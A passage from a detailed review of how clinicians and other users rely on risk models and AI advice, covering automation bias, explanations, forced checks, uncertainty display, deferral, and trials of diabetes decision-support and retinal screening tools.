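A doctor who first estimates a risk of 10%, sees 30% from a model, and settles on 16% has moved 6 of the 20 points toward the model, giving its advice a weight of 0.3. Rosbach and colleagues cite general research in which the average weight is also 0.3. Independent advice as good as one's own estimate should get a weight of about 0.5, and a better model should get more. Palfi, Arora and Kostopoulou note in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* that people discount advice most when it contradicts what they already think, which is also when it could help them most. But the general practitioners in their experiment gave an algorithm's cancer estimates an average weight of 0.54, so doctors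 don't always discount an algorithm's advice heavily.

*Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* (Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi, 2022) comes closer to an actual clinical decision. In this study, 157 English general practitioners read 20 written cases of possible bowel cancer. They estimated the risk, said how likely they were to refer the patient urgently, and then saw an algorithm's estimate based on age, symptoms and other facts from the record. Their inclination to refer changed in 26% of cases, and their decision reversed in 3%.

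Many cases required no switch, so the 3% is not necessarily a sign of stubbornness. The national guideline recommends referral at a risk of 3% or more, so a doctor who estimates 20% and then sees the algorithm's 8% should lower the estimate but still refer the patient. The doctors' decisions became more consistent with the guideline, and the algorithm had the most influence on those who had underestimated the risk. This caution is reasonable if a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary referral. Half of the doctors also read how researchers had developed and tested the algorithm, which made them like it more but had no clear effect on their decisions.

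A trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, is a stronger sign that people can miss out on a model's help. Fifty physicians worked through complex written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have asked the model poor questions. The trial didn't test either explanation.

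Seeing a model make a mistake can also put people off using it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes cases in which trust collapsed after an error even though the system was performing as well as expected. A model that is right 90% of the time has an 88% chance of making at least one error in its first 20 cases. If one visible error is enough to make someone stop using a model, even a model this accurate would lose most of its users within 20 cases.

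Sánchez describes a sepsis alert that hundreds of US hospitals used before independent researchers had evaluated it. When they did, on 38,455 hospital stays, it had an AUC of 0.63, about the same as DERRI, and 88% of its alerts were false. By the threshold rule, an alert with a 12% chance of being real is still worth checking if missing a case is more than about seven times as bad as making an unnecessary check, even though a nurse who dismissed every alert would be right 88% of the time.

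### Skill after long use

A person who relies on a model for months may become worse at the task without it. Sánchez reviews the main evidence, a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish colonoscopy centres. The centres had introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the video image, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without the AI.

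The drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Its cause is less certain, because the study compared two periods. The patients may have differed, especially if doctors tended to use the AI for particular kinds of patients, and other things at the centres may have changed. Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may have lost vigilance rather than skill, and three months of data are too few to tell which. Vigilance might return quickly if the AI were switched off for good.

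In two randomized trials that Sánchez cites, using the AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma by about 9 and 14 percentage points. If relying on the AI lowers that share by 6 points in examinations without it, a centre still finds adenomas in more examinations overall once it uses the AI in more than 30% to 40% of them. The calculation is rough because the trials took place elsewhere, but it suggests that loss of skill matters most where the tool is available only some of the time or might suddenly fail.

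Practice with a model may even improve a person's own risk estimates. The general practitioners' unaided estimates moved closer to the algorithm's as they worked through the 20 cases. They gave their own estimate before they saw the algorithm's, so every case gave them feedback. A clinician who only reads the algorithm's estimate gets no such practice. Kostopoulou and colleagues tested the doctors over two short sessions, so the improvement may not last.

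### What carries over to risk estimates

Most of these experiments used images or written diagnoses with a known answer. A readmission or default model gives a probability, and a single outcome can't show that the probability was wrong. If a patient's true risk is 25% and the model estimates 10%, a clinician may find nothing in the file to reveal the mistake. Following the estimate would then be an error, but not automation bias, because the clinician had no evidence against it. Checking the model's calibration would help catch such errors, while more vigilance from the clinician wouldn't help much.

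Jabbour and colleagues used a biased model that was wrong about a whole cohort, which is the closest match to how dashboard models fail. Kostopoulou and colleagues used the closest match to a dashboard's display, a single risk figure calculated from facts in the record, but they never made the figure wrong. Language models differ from both because they give reasons in fluent prose. Sánchez considers it plausible that this makes people more trusting, but found no direct test of it. A number alone is less persuasive, but it also gives people no reasoning to check.

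The size of these effects is a poor guide to real use because the researchers planted so many errors. In the table, the model is wrong in 20% of cases. Clinicians would have been right in 70% of those, and they change a quarter of these right answers, so a right answer becomes wrong in 3.5% of all cases. If the model were wrong in only 5% of cases, the figure would fall to 0.9%. Rarer errors might make people less watchful, but even if they changed half of their right answers, the figure would be only 1.75%.

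Errors of omission probably carry over best, since leaving patients off a hospital's high-risk list implies that they can be ignored. Microsoft's readmission model correctly flagged 24 patients and missed 159 who were readmitted. Suppose that clinicians on their own would have arranged follow-up for half of each group, and that they skip a quarter of those follow-ups when the model doesn't flag the patient, as in the table. With the model, at most 12 more patients who needed follow-up would get it, and about 20 would lose it.

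## What helps people catch a model's mistakes?

Hiding the model would have prevented all seven negative consultations in the table of 200 cases, but the clinicians would also have lost the model's 24 corrections. A hospital or bank wants appropriate reliance, which means people follow the model's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

Researchers have to measure a remedy's effect separately for right and wrong recommendations, because its effect on overall accuracy depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a warning raises people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when the model is wrong and lowers it by 5 points when the model is right. In an experiment where half of the recommendations are wrong, the warning raises overall accuracy by 7.5 points. In a hospital where the model is wrong one time in ten, the same warning lowers overall accuracy by 2.5 points.

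### Explanations that people like

Dashboards mainly offer explanations of a model's estimates. In theory, someone who sees why a model gave an estimate can notice a bad reason and reject the estimate. Developers of diabetes tools have mostly tested whether people like and understand the explanations, which is easier to measure than whether the explanations help people catch mistakes.

*Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* (Bhattacharya, Ooge and colleagues, 2023) presents a dashboard built around a logistic regression that estimates a patient's risk of developing type 2 diabetes. One panel compares the patient's values with the recommended ranges and with other patients' values. Another lists the inputs that raised or lowered the estimate. A third uses DiCE to suggest changes only to things the patient can influence, such as waist size or exercise.

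Eleven health professionals tried a mock-up of the dashboard, and then 45 professionals and 51 people with diabetes tested a working version online. Of the 45 professionals, 91% correctly answered questions about a patient's risk and whether it was improving, and 96% could say why the dashboard showed a high or low risk. Only 73% could compare a patient with others. All of them could suggest ways to lower the risk, but 31% didn't justify their suggestions adequately. The patients scored lower on all four tasks. Both groups preferred the panel with the patient's values and recommended ranges to the panel based on feature importance.

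These tasks tested whether people could read the dashboard, but none required anyone to notice a wrong prediction. The researchers also treat trust as a measure of success. Two-thirds of the professionals said they would always trust the panel that shows the predicted risk, although some may have been thinking of the patient's records, which are in the same panel. The model was wrong in 9% of its test cases, so nobody should always trust its predictions.

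Researchers have tested other diabetes tools in similar ways. Hendawi, Li and Roy surveyed medical professionals about their understanding, trust and satisfaction (*A Mobile App That Addresses Interpretability Challenges in Machine Learning–Based Diabetes Predictions*, 2023). Chari, Acharya and colleagues asked four medical experts to assess a dashboard that predicts kidney disease in people with type 2 diabetes (*Informing Clinical Assessment by Contextualizing Post-Hoc Explanations of Risk Prediction Models*, 2023).

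Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) asked questions with right and wrong answers in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*. Their system, TalkToModel, replaces the dashboard's panels with a chat window. A language model translates a typed question, such as how important BMI is for patients over 30, into a command. The software runs the command and puts the result into a prewritten sentence, so the language model can mistranslate the question but can't make up the figures in the answer.

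Forty-five health workers, nearly all without machine-learning experience, were asked ten questions about a diabetes model, half to be answered with TalkToModel and half with a popular open-source dashboard. With TalkToModel, they answered 86% of the questions and got 92% of those right. With the dashboard, they answered 75% and got 66% of those right. If unanswered questions count as wrong, the scores are about 79% and 49%. Of the health workers, 73% said they would rather use TalkToModel in future. Across all participants, including 13 people with machine-learning training, the median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard.

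The study measured preference and a narrow kind of understanding. One question was whether glucose mattered more than age in the prediction for patient 49. A nurse can answer that correctly without knowing whether the prediction is right. The result is still a warning for hospitals, because nearly half of the health workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions about the most important inputs for one patient. Those are the explanations a clinician would most likely use in practice.

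TalkToModel can also describe the patients for whom the model is often wrong. In a sample conversation, it identifies a group of 53 patients older than 30, with a BMI above 27 and fairly low glucose, for whom the model was wrong 62% of the time. A clinician who knew this would have a good reason to doubt the next prediction for such a patient, but Slack and colleagues didn't test whether the information improved decisions.

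### Explanations when the model is wrong

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft (2018) tested whether people who can see how a model works are better at spotting its mistakes. For *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, they recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments on estimating apartment prices. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the model's formula, which used either two or eight inputs.

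In one experiment, a model's formula for apartment prices added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overvalued a test apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula could have spotted the problem from it, but they stayed closer to the wrong prediction than people who couldn't see it. The result was the same when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices. On ordinary apartments, seeing a simple formula didn't make people follow the model more closely, although they would have done better if they had.

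Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra detail distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In a later experiment, participants estimated the prices before they learned about the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In another, showing some participants a note that the apartment was unusual almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the formula. A hospital could similarly mark patients whose values are rare in the training data, at little cost.

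In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal and colleagues tested what explanations add when people already see how confident the AI is. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive and answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. On beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced its answer scored 88%.

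The average combines two opposite effects. For the beer reviews and the law school questions, explanations of the AI's answer made people more likely to agree with it whether it was right or wrong, so they raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. For the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could recognise its mistakes on those reviews without help, so they may have learned to be careful. On both kinds of reviews, participants found explanations written by a researcher more useful than the AI's, but were no more accurate with them.

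Explanations can also lead data scientists to trust a model too much when they consider whether to deploy it, according to research cited by Bansal and colleagues, apparently the 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues. The research relied on ratings of trust, which are weaker evidence than a count of wrong decisions. The finding still matters because data scientists are the main intended users of Microsoft's dashboard, and their mistakes can affect every patient or applicant the model later assesses.

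An explanation is most likely to help when it makes the answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review on medical education, reports that people defer more to AI when its answers are harder to check.

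People usually can't verify Shapley values. A clinician, for example, has no way to check whether four earlier hospital stays should add nine points to a patient's risk. But a list of inputs can reveal an error in the data. In the German severance case, any loan officer who knew about the severance payment would have seen the error if the screen had listed "no income" as the main reason for the red light.

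Recent work on clinicians is no more encouraging about explanations in general. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that almost every type of explanation has changed how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations made no clear difference to the harm a biased model caused.

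### Deciding first, waiting or asking

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think about a case before they accept advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 online participants. The participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals.

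The researchers compared three forced checks with a version without AI and with versions that showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the first check, people made their own choice before seeing the suggestion, and could then change it. In the second, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

The table gives the share of meals for which people found the right ingredient. The figures for meals where the AI was right are a rough calculation from the other two columns:

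| | AI wrong | AI right | All meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 40% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 8% | 72% | 56% |
| Forced checks | 27% | 67% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people with forced checks found the right ingredient more than three times as often as people who saw the suggestion immediately, but they still did much worse than people without AI. When the AI was right, the checks seem to have lowered accuracy by about five points, so total accuracy hardly changed. If these figures are correct, the checks would raise total accuracy only where the AI is wrong in more than about 21% of cases. The five-point loss may be due to chance, but a test that used only wrong advice could not have detected it.

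The checks reduced people's reliance on the AI more when it was wrong than when it was right. Without them, people chose the AI's ingredient for 72% of meals when it was right and 64% when it was wrong, so they hardly distinguished between good and bad advice. With the checks, the figures were 67% and 48%, which is better but still far from reliably spotting mistakes.

Forced checks also take time and annoy people. A 30-second wait on each file adds 50 minutes for a loan officer with 100 files. Participants found the versions with checks more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least. A hospital that chose its dashboard by a satisfaction survey might therefore pick the one that helps its clinicians least in catching the model's mistakes.

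The results may not carry over to risk estimates. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment (n = 373) in which three forced checks did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The checks were least effective for people who don't enjoy demanding thinking. One plausible reason is that deciding first helps only if the first judgment is reasonably accurate. Most people have some idea which food on a plate is starchy, but a clinician who can't estimate a patient's risk won't notice the model's wrong estimate just because they wrote down a guess first.

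Too many checks can also backfire. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forced checks may have worsened automation bias, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians, who may start ignoring warnings when there are too many. A bank could limit the problem by requiring a first judgment only for loans close to the threshold.

### Showing uncertainty

A confidence figure is the simplest way to show that a model may be wrong. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, every participant who had AI help saw one, so the results don't show how much it contributed. Ninety participants mentioned using it, and about a quarter of them had a fixed cutoff, usually between 80% and 100%, below which they were likely to distrust the AI. That strategy works only if the figures are well calibrated. The original figures for the reviews were not well calibrated, so the researchers corrected them before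 the experiment.

A model's confidence can be misleading when one kind of error is worse than the other. The bank in the earlier example approves only applicants whose risk of default is below 16.7%, so it would not approve an applicant with a 17% risk. For that applicant, a dashboard could report 83% confidence that the loan will be repaid, which sounds like a clear approval. The loan officer needs to know how close the estimate is to the threshold.

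Conformal prediction gives a set of plausible answers instead of a single one. Suppose that a model estimates which type of diabetes a patient has. The clinic takes 99 past patients whose type it knows and whose records the developers didn't use for training. For each, it notes the probability that the model gave to the correct type. To get sets that contain the correct type at least 90% of the time, it takes the tenth-lowest of these probabilities as a cutoff. If that is 0.15, the set for a new patient includes every type with a probability of at least 0.15:

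| Patient | Type 2 | Type 1 | Other | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | type 2 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | type 2 or type 1 |

A doctor might accept the answer for patient A but order an antibody test for patient B to tell the two types apart. The 90% guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, as long as new patients are like the 99 past ones.

But the guarantee is an average over all patients, so it can be nearly useless for a rare outcome. In the readmission data, if every patient's set contained only "will not return", the sets would be right 88.7% of the time. That is almost enough to meet a 90% guarantee, but the sets would miss every patient who returned. The hospital can avoid this by choosing separate cutoffs for patients who returned and patients who didn't. With a weak model, however, most sets would then contain both outcomes,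 and the clinician would learn little from them.

A set also doesn't show the doctor which of its answers is right. Bansal and colleagues tested a related idea by showing people the evidence for the two most likely answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. People need some way to find a better answer, such as the antibody test, to benefit from a warning.

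### Leaving doubtful cases to people

A model can also withhold its advice when it is uncertain, which is called deferral or abstention. The German banks' yellow light is an example. Unlike showing advice with a low confidence figure, deferral leaves no wrong suggestion to influence the person.

The review tasks show how well people could do by relying on the AI only when it is more confident. Bansal and colleagues used 50 reviews of each kind and split them at the AI's median confidence. The AI was right on 24 of the 25 reviews where it was more confident, but on only 18 of the other 25. If people accepted the AI's answers to the first 25 and judged the rest alone, with the 82% accuracy they had on beer reviews overall, they would score 89%. People also scored 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence for every review.

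The calculation probably overstates the benefit of deferral, because the reviews that were difficult for the AI may have been difficult for people too. If people were right on fewer than 72% of the uncertain reviews, letting the AI decide those as well would have been better. A hospital therefore has to compare its clinicians' accuracy with the model's on the cases it plans to defer, not on average across all cases.

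Deferral also can't help with a mistake the model makes confidently, like the one wrong answer among the 25 confident ones, and it might even make such mistakes harder to catch. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) proposes that people who consider themselves experts will accept more of a system's advice if it sometimes abstains, because they no longer have to weigh a recommendation in every case. If so, they would benefit more from the 24 right answers but be less likely to question the wrong one.

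The display must also show when the model has abstained. On a list that flags only high-risk patients, an unflagged patient looks the same whether the model estimated a low risk or gave no estimate. A nurse who assumed the risk was low could skip a call to a patient about whom the model was most uncertain.

### A nudge for physicians

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a nudge that combined a general reminder with a warning about each recommendation. They randomly assigned 72 physicians to diagnose six written cases with or without the nudge. The physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six. All the physicians had AI training, so the trial tested what the nudge adds to that training.

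The nudge had two parts. At the top of the panel, physicians saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests. Next to each recommendation, they saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light, based on the average rating by three language models from different developers. According to the plan on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, red meant that this average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green meant that all three models were 100% confident, and orange meant anything in between.

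Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, because they were using a fairly recent language model and the nudge took them little effort. But the score averages results from flawed and correct recommendations. The nudge may have raised scores by about 15 points on the flawed cases without affecting the others, but a gain of 20 points on the flawed cases and a loss of 5 on the correct ones would give almost the same average. A nudge with the second pattern could do more harm than good in ordinary practice, where far fewer than half of the recommendations are seriously wrong.

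The two parts of the nudge may also have had different effects. ChatGPT's general accuracy is the same for every case, so showing it mainly raises or lowers reliance on all its advice. The traffic light is effectively a second opinion on each recommendation, so it can improve appropriate reliance. A red light gives a physician reason to doubt one recommendation without doubting the rest. Everyone in the nudge group saw both parts, so we can't tell from the overall result which helped.

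The light may work less well in a clinic. Other language models may easily detect an error that a researcher inserted into ChatGPT's answer, but they may be worse at detecting ChatGPT's own errors, because they were trained on much of the same text and could make the same mistakes. The plan also listed GPT-5.1 as one of the three raters, so the same model would have helped rate its own advice.

A second readmission model trained on the same hospital records would probably miss many of the same patients as the first. The hospital could instead base its warning light on the first model's past errors. For example, it could show an orange light for patients the model didn't flag who have had at least three previous stays, because many such patients in Microsoft's demonstration were readmitted. Before relying on the light, the hospital would need to check whether clinicians then arrange follow-up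 for more of the patients who are later readmitted, and how many extra calls they make to patients who aren't.

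## Do decision-support tools improve diabetes care?

Developers usually judge a diabetes model by its accuracy on past records. Far fewer studies measure whether clinicians change their decisions when they see its output, or whether patients' blood sugar then improves, and trials have rarely been large enough to detect harm. Studies also test two different kinds of tool, and success with one is weak evidence that the other works. Rule-based tools apply rules that experts wrote, such as suggesting a second drug when HbA1c stays high on the first, while machine-learning tools derive their advice from data.

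### Accuracy on past records

*Machine Learning Models for Glycemic Prediction* (Yang, Abudukeremu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 270 studies of models that predict the blood sugar of people with diabetes. Some models forecast a value, and others are classifiers that predict an event such as dangerously low blood sugar. Only two studies evaluated a model prospectively, on new patients as their data came in, so almost all the published evidence about these models comes from data that had already been collected. Ten studies tested a model on an outside group of patients, 13 checked its calibration, and seven looked at how people would use it.

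The classifiers did well on those data, with a pooled AUC of 0.926, but that figure combines only 13 estimates. Yang and colleagues assessed the studies behind their pooled results and rated 24 of 28 analyses as having a high risk of bias. Half of the studies that gave a sample size had 42 participants or fewer.

Models for detecting undiagnosed disease have the same problem. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes*, found 26 studies of models for prediabetes (blood sugar above normal but below the level for diabetes). Only one study tested its model on independent groups of patients. That model's AUC fell from 0.746 to 0.590 in one group and to 0.523, barely better than guessing, in the other.

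The choice of outcome can also make a model look better than it is. *Machine learning in precision diabetes care and cardiovascular risk prediction* (Oikonomou and Khera, 2023) describes a classifier with an AUC of 0.86 for recognising people who already had a diabetes diagnosis. For people whose laboratory results showed undiagnosed diabetes, the AUC was 0.73, which is the relevant figure for a clinic that wants to find new cases. In the records of one US health system, different ways of defining diabetes agreed with each other only 50% to 86% of the time, so two hospitals may define diabetes differently and train their models on different groups of patients.

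### Whether clinicians act on the advice

The best-known rule-based tool is the Diabetes Wizard from HealthPartners, a health system in Minnesota. It reads the patient's electronic record during a visit and suggests treatment changes. O'Connor and colleagues (2011) tested it in *Impact of Electronic Health Record Clinical Decision Support on Diabetes Care*, a randomised trial with 11 clinics, 41 physicians and 2,556 patients. Physicians who had the tool used it at about 63% of visits by adults with diabetes. The clinics initially encouraged its use with feedback and payments, and moderate use continued for more than a year after these stopped.

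*The personalization paradigm* reports on a tool in Kenya and Ghana that recommended stronger treatment for 1,415 patients. Clinicians intensified treatment for 831 of them (59%). Of the patients with a later blood sugar result, 34% of those with intensified treatment reached their target, compared with 12% of the others. This doesn't show that the tool helped, because clinicians chose whose treatment to intensify and may have held back with patients who were frail or didn't take their drugs. About a quarter of the patients also had no follow-up result, and the study had no comparison group of clinicians working without the tool.

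*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which hospital doctors adopted 752 of 760 recommendations on insulin doses. A dose for the next day is easy to accept because someone has to prescribe one anyway, and the staff can correct it a day later. A suggestion to add a drug at a clinic visit is harder to accept because it means a conversation with the patient, perhaps about cost or injections. Acceptance rates therefore reflect the kind of decision as well as the quality of the advice.

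### Blood sugar with rule-based tools

In the Diabetes Wizard trial, HbA1c improved by 0.26 percentage points more in clinics with the tool than in clinics without it (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.47). More patients in the clinics with the tool kept their systolic blood pressure under control (80.2%, compared with 75.1% in the other clinics), but cholesterol did not improve. The effect on HbA1c is small for one patient but worth having across a whole clinic, since the tool takes little time per visit.

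However, Heselmans, Delvaux and colleagues (2020), in *Computerized clinical decision support system for diabetes in primary care*, ran a cluster-randomised trial, which assigns whole groups rather than single patients, and found no improvement in the quality of diabetes care. The two trials tested different software in different health systems, so we can only guess why their results differed. One possible reason is how much work the tool saves, since a simple reminder leaves most of the work to the doctor. Sperl-Hillen, Rossom and colleagues (2019), in *Priorities Wizard*, describe a later HealthPartners system that does more. It identifies the patients with the most to gain, ranks their treatment options, shows them to both patient and clinician, and helps the clinician order the drug or test.

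### Blood sugar with insulin-dosing tools

Most trials of machine learning in diabetes treatment concern insulin doses. They usually measure time in range, the share of the day when a sensor under the skin records blood sugar between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

In *Insulin Dose Optimization Using an Automated Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System*, Nimri and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned insulin pump users aged 10 to 21 with type 1 diabetes to two groups of 54. For six months, one group had their pump settings adjusted by physicians and the other on the advice of decision-support software. According to Wu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Type 1 Diabetes Management*, time in range at the end was 50.2% with the software and 51.6% with the physicians. HbA1c fell by 0.32 points with the software and 0.19 with the physicians, a difference that could easily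 be due to chance.

The trial established noninferiority, meaning that the software was not worse than the physicians by more than a margin chosen in advance. This result is useful where specialists are scarce. It is hard to tell how much machine learning contributed to it because, as *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes* points out, the developers did not fully disclose the algorithm.

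Ying and colleagues tested a machine-learning tool on 149 patients with type 2 diabetes in three Chinese hospitals. For five days, one group received doses that the tool recommended and a doctor confirmed, while senior endocrinologists set the doses for the other group. Patients' glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the tool and 73.6% without it. The difference was 2.7 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 8.0. The lower end was above −6, the limit the trial had set for how much worse the tool could be.

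The doctors changed almost none of the tool's doses, so this was close to a trial of automation. The tool's doses were about as good as a senior specialist's over five days on a specialist ward. No group of specialists used the tool as a second opinion, so the trial doesn't show whether a senior specialist does better with it. A hospital without endocrinologists might gain more, but the trial did not include one.

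Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues (2025) report the clearest improvement in *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses*. They randomised 84 adults with type 1 diabetes who inject insulin several times a day. Both groups had a phone app that calculated mealtime doses. For one group, an algorithm also used the past week's glucose readings to recommend new settings every week. After 12 weeks, HbA1c had fallen by 0.55 points with the weekly advice and 0.14 without it, a difference of 0.40 (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.75). HbA1c had risen by at least half a point in 2% of the people who received the weekly advice and 21% of those who didn't.

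There are two reasons for caution. First, the sensors recorded no difference in time in range, although a drop in HbA1c of that size would normally increase it. Kobayati and colleagues suggest that the trial was too small and the sensors too inaccurate to detect a difference. Second, the trial tested the algorithm together with weekly adjustment, which people with diabetes rarely get. A nurse who reviewed the readings every week might have done as well, though at a much higher cost.

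In this trial, patients overrode 41 of the algorithm's 504 recommendations. Clinicians reviewed 50 large dose changes before the patients saw them and approved all of them without alteration. The review may still have been a sensible precaution.

Earlier trials of similar tools were disappointing. Two of them, PEPPER and ABC4D, tested software that recommends a mealtime dose by looking up similar past meals and adjusting for their outcomes. In the figures Wu and colleagues collected, time in range was 62.5% with PEPPER and 58.4% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Time in range rose by 0.1 percentage points with ABC4D, compared with 1.9 in the control group. Participants also more often felt that their blood sugar was too low when using PEPPER, although the sensors recorded no increase.

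*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) excluded tools that only follow fixed rules and found just seven randomised trials, which differed too much to combine. Some tested pumps that deliver insulin automatically, without anyone deciding each dose.

Reviews that cover digital diabetes care more broadly report larger effects. *Effectiveness of Digital Diabetes Management Technology on Blood Glucose* pooled 12 studies of type 2 diabetes care at home and found that HbA1c fell by 0.52 points more than in control groups. *Effect of digital health interventions on glycaemic control* found a difference of 0.58 points in low- and middle-income countries, though results varied greatly between studies. The interventions were mostly apps, phone calls and text messages for patients,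 so these results don't show how well a clinician's dashboard works.

An automated programme has also matched human coaching in diabetes prevention. *Artificial intelligence in obesity management* describes Mathioudakis and colleagues' 2025 trial of 368 adults who had prediabetes and were overweight. After a year, 31.7% of those in a fully automated lifestyle programme had met its combined goals for HbA1c, weight and exercise, compared with 31.9% of those with human coaches. More people started the automated programme (93.4% against 82.7%), perhaps because they didn't have to arrange sessions.

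### Harm to patients

The main immediate danger of insulin advice is severe hypoglycaemia, blood sugar so low that the patient needs another person's help. In the trial by Nimri and colleagues, the physicians' group had two such episodes and one case of ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids from too little insulin. The software group had neither. Rodrigues and colleagues found no increase in serious events in the trials they reviewed.

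A lack of severe episodes among so few patients is weak reassurance. If nobody in a group of 54 has a severe episode, the true rate over the same period could still be as high as about 5%. One trial in the review had only six participants. None of the insulin-advice trials described here lasted longer than six months, so they can't show whether the tools reduce blindness, foot amputations or deaths. For those outcomes, the case for the tools rests on the well-established link between long-term blood sugar control and complications.

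### Readmission: the estimate or the follow-up?

The Philadelphia trial by Rubin and colleagues used a risk estimate to decide who could take part. Of the 45 patients who received extra follow-up, 14 (31.1%) were readmitted to hospital within 30 days, compared with 15 of the 46 (32.6%) who received usual care. Among patients whose HbA1c was above 7%, 8 of 34 with extra follow-up and 11 of 35 with usual care were readmitted. This subgroup difference would matter if it were real, but the trial was a pilot, and a difference of three patients could easily be due to chance.

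Even a clear success would not have shown that the risk estimate helped, because the groups differed only in their follow-up. To test the estimate, a hospital would have to give two groups the same amount of follow-up, choosing patients by predicted risk in one and by staff judgment in the other.

The invented table of 1,000 discharges shows how the model and the follow-up might each contribute. The model flagged 200 patients, of whom 40 returned to the hospital. If follow-up prevents one return in ten, nurses would prevent four returns by calling the flagged patients. If they called 200 patients at random, they would reach about 23 who would otherwise return and prevent about two returns. Using the model to choose patients therefore nearly doubles the number of returns prevented, but even a perfect ranking would prevent none if the follow-up didn't work.

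The evidence from heart failure is similar. *Allocating Scarce Resources in Real-Time to Reduce Heart Failure Readmissions* (Amarasingham et al., 2013) describes a Dallas hospital that used a model to direct intensive follow-up to high-risk patients. Readmissions for heart failure fell from 26.2% to 21.2%. The study compared two periods without randomisation, and it too tested the model and the follow-up together. No comparable evidence shows that giving clinicians a risk percentage at discharge, without extra staff to act on it, keeps people with diabetes out of hospital.

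### Retinal screening with a reader

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Screening programmes photograph the retina and refer patients with moderate or worse damage. A classifier can either advise the person who grades the photograph or replace that person, so retinal screening is the best place in diabetes care to compare informing a decision with automating it.

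Sayres and colleagues (2019) tested advice in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading for Diabetic Retinopathy*. Ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 past images. They saw some alone, some with the model's estimates for each grade of disease, and some with those estimates and a heatmap marking the parts of the image that had influenced the model. The last two columns apply the results to 1,000 invented patients, 100 of whom have moderate or worse disease:

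| | Diseased patients caught | Healthy patients cleared | Cases missed | False referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 79.4% | 96.6% | 21 | 31 |
| Model's grades | 87.5% | 96.1% | 13 | 35 |
| Grades and heatmap | 88.7% | 95.5% | 11 | 41 |

The model's grades helped readers a great deal. With the heatmap added, readers caught perhaps one more patient in 1,000 and made about five more false referrals. For patients with no retinopathy, readers were less accurate with the heatmap than without help, probably because a highlighted patch looks like a finding. Retina specialists using the model were more accurate than either the specialists or the model alone, which is one of the few cases of complementarity in diabetes care. Readers were also slower with help, though they sped up with practice.

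*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) is an observational study of Google's system in 11 clinics in Thailand. Nurses photographed patients' eyes, often in rooms that they could not darken. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade reliably. Some of the patients then had to travel to a specialist on another day, even when a nurse could see nothing wrong in the picture. Slow internet connections held up the queue, and some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because a referral could mean a long journey.

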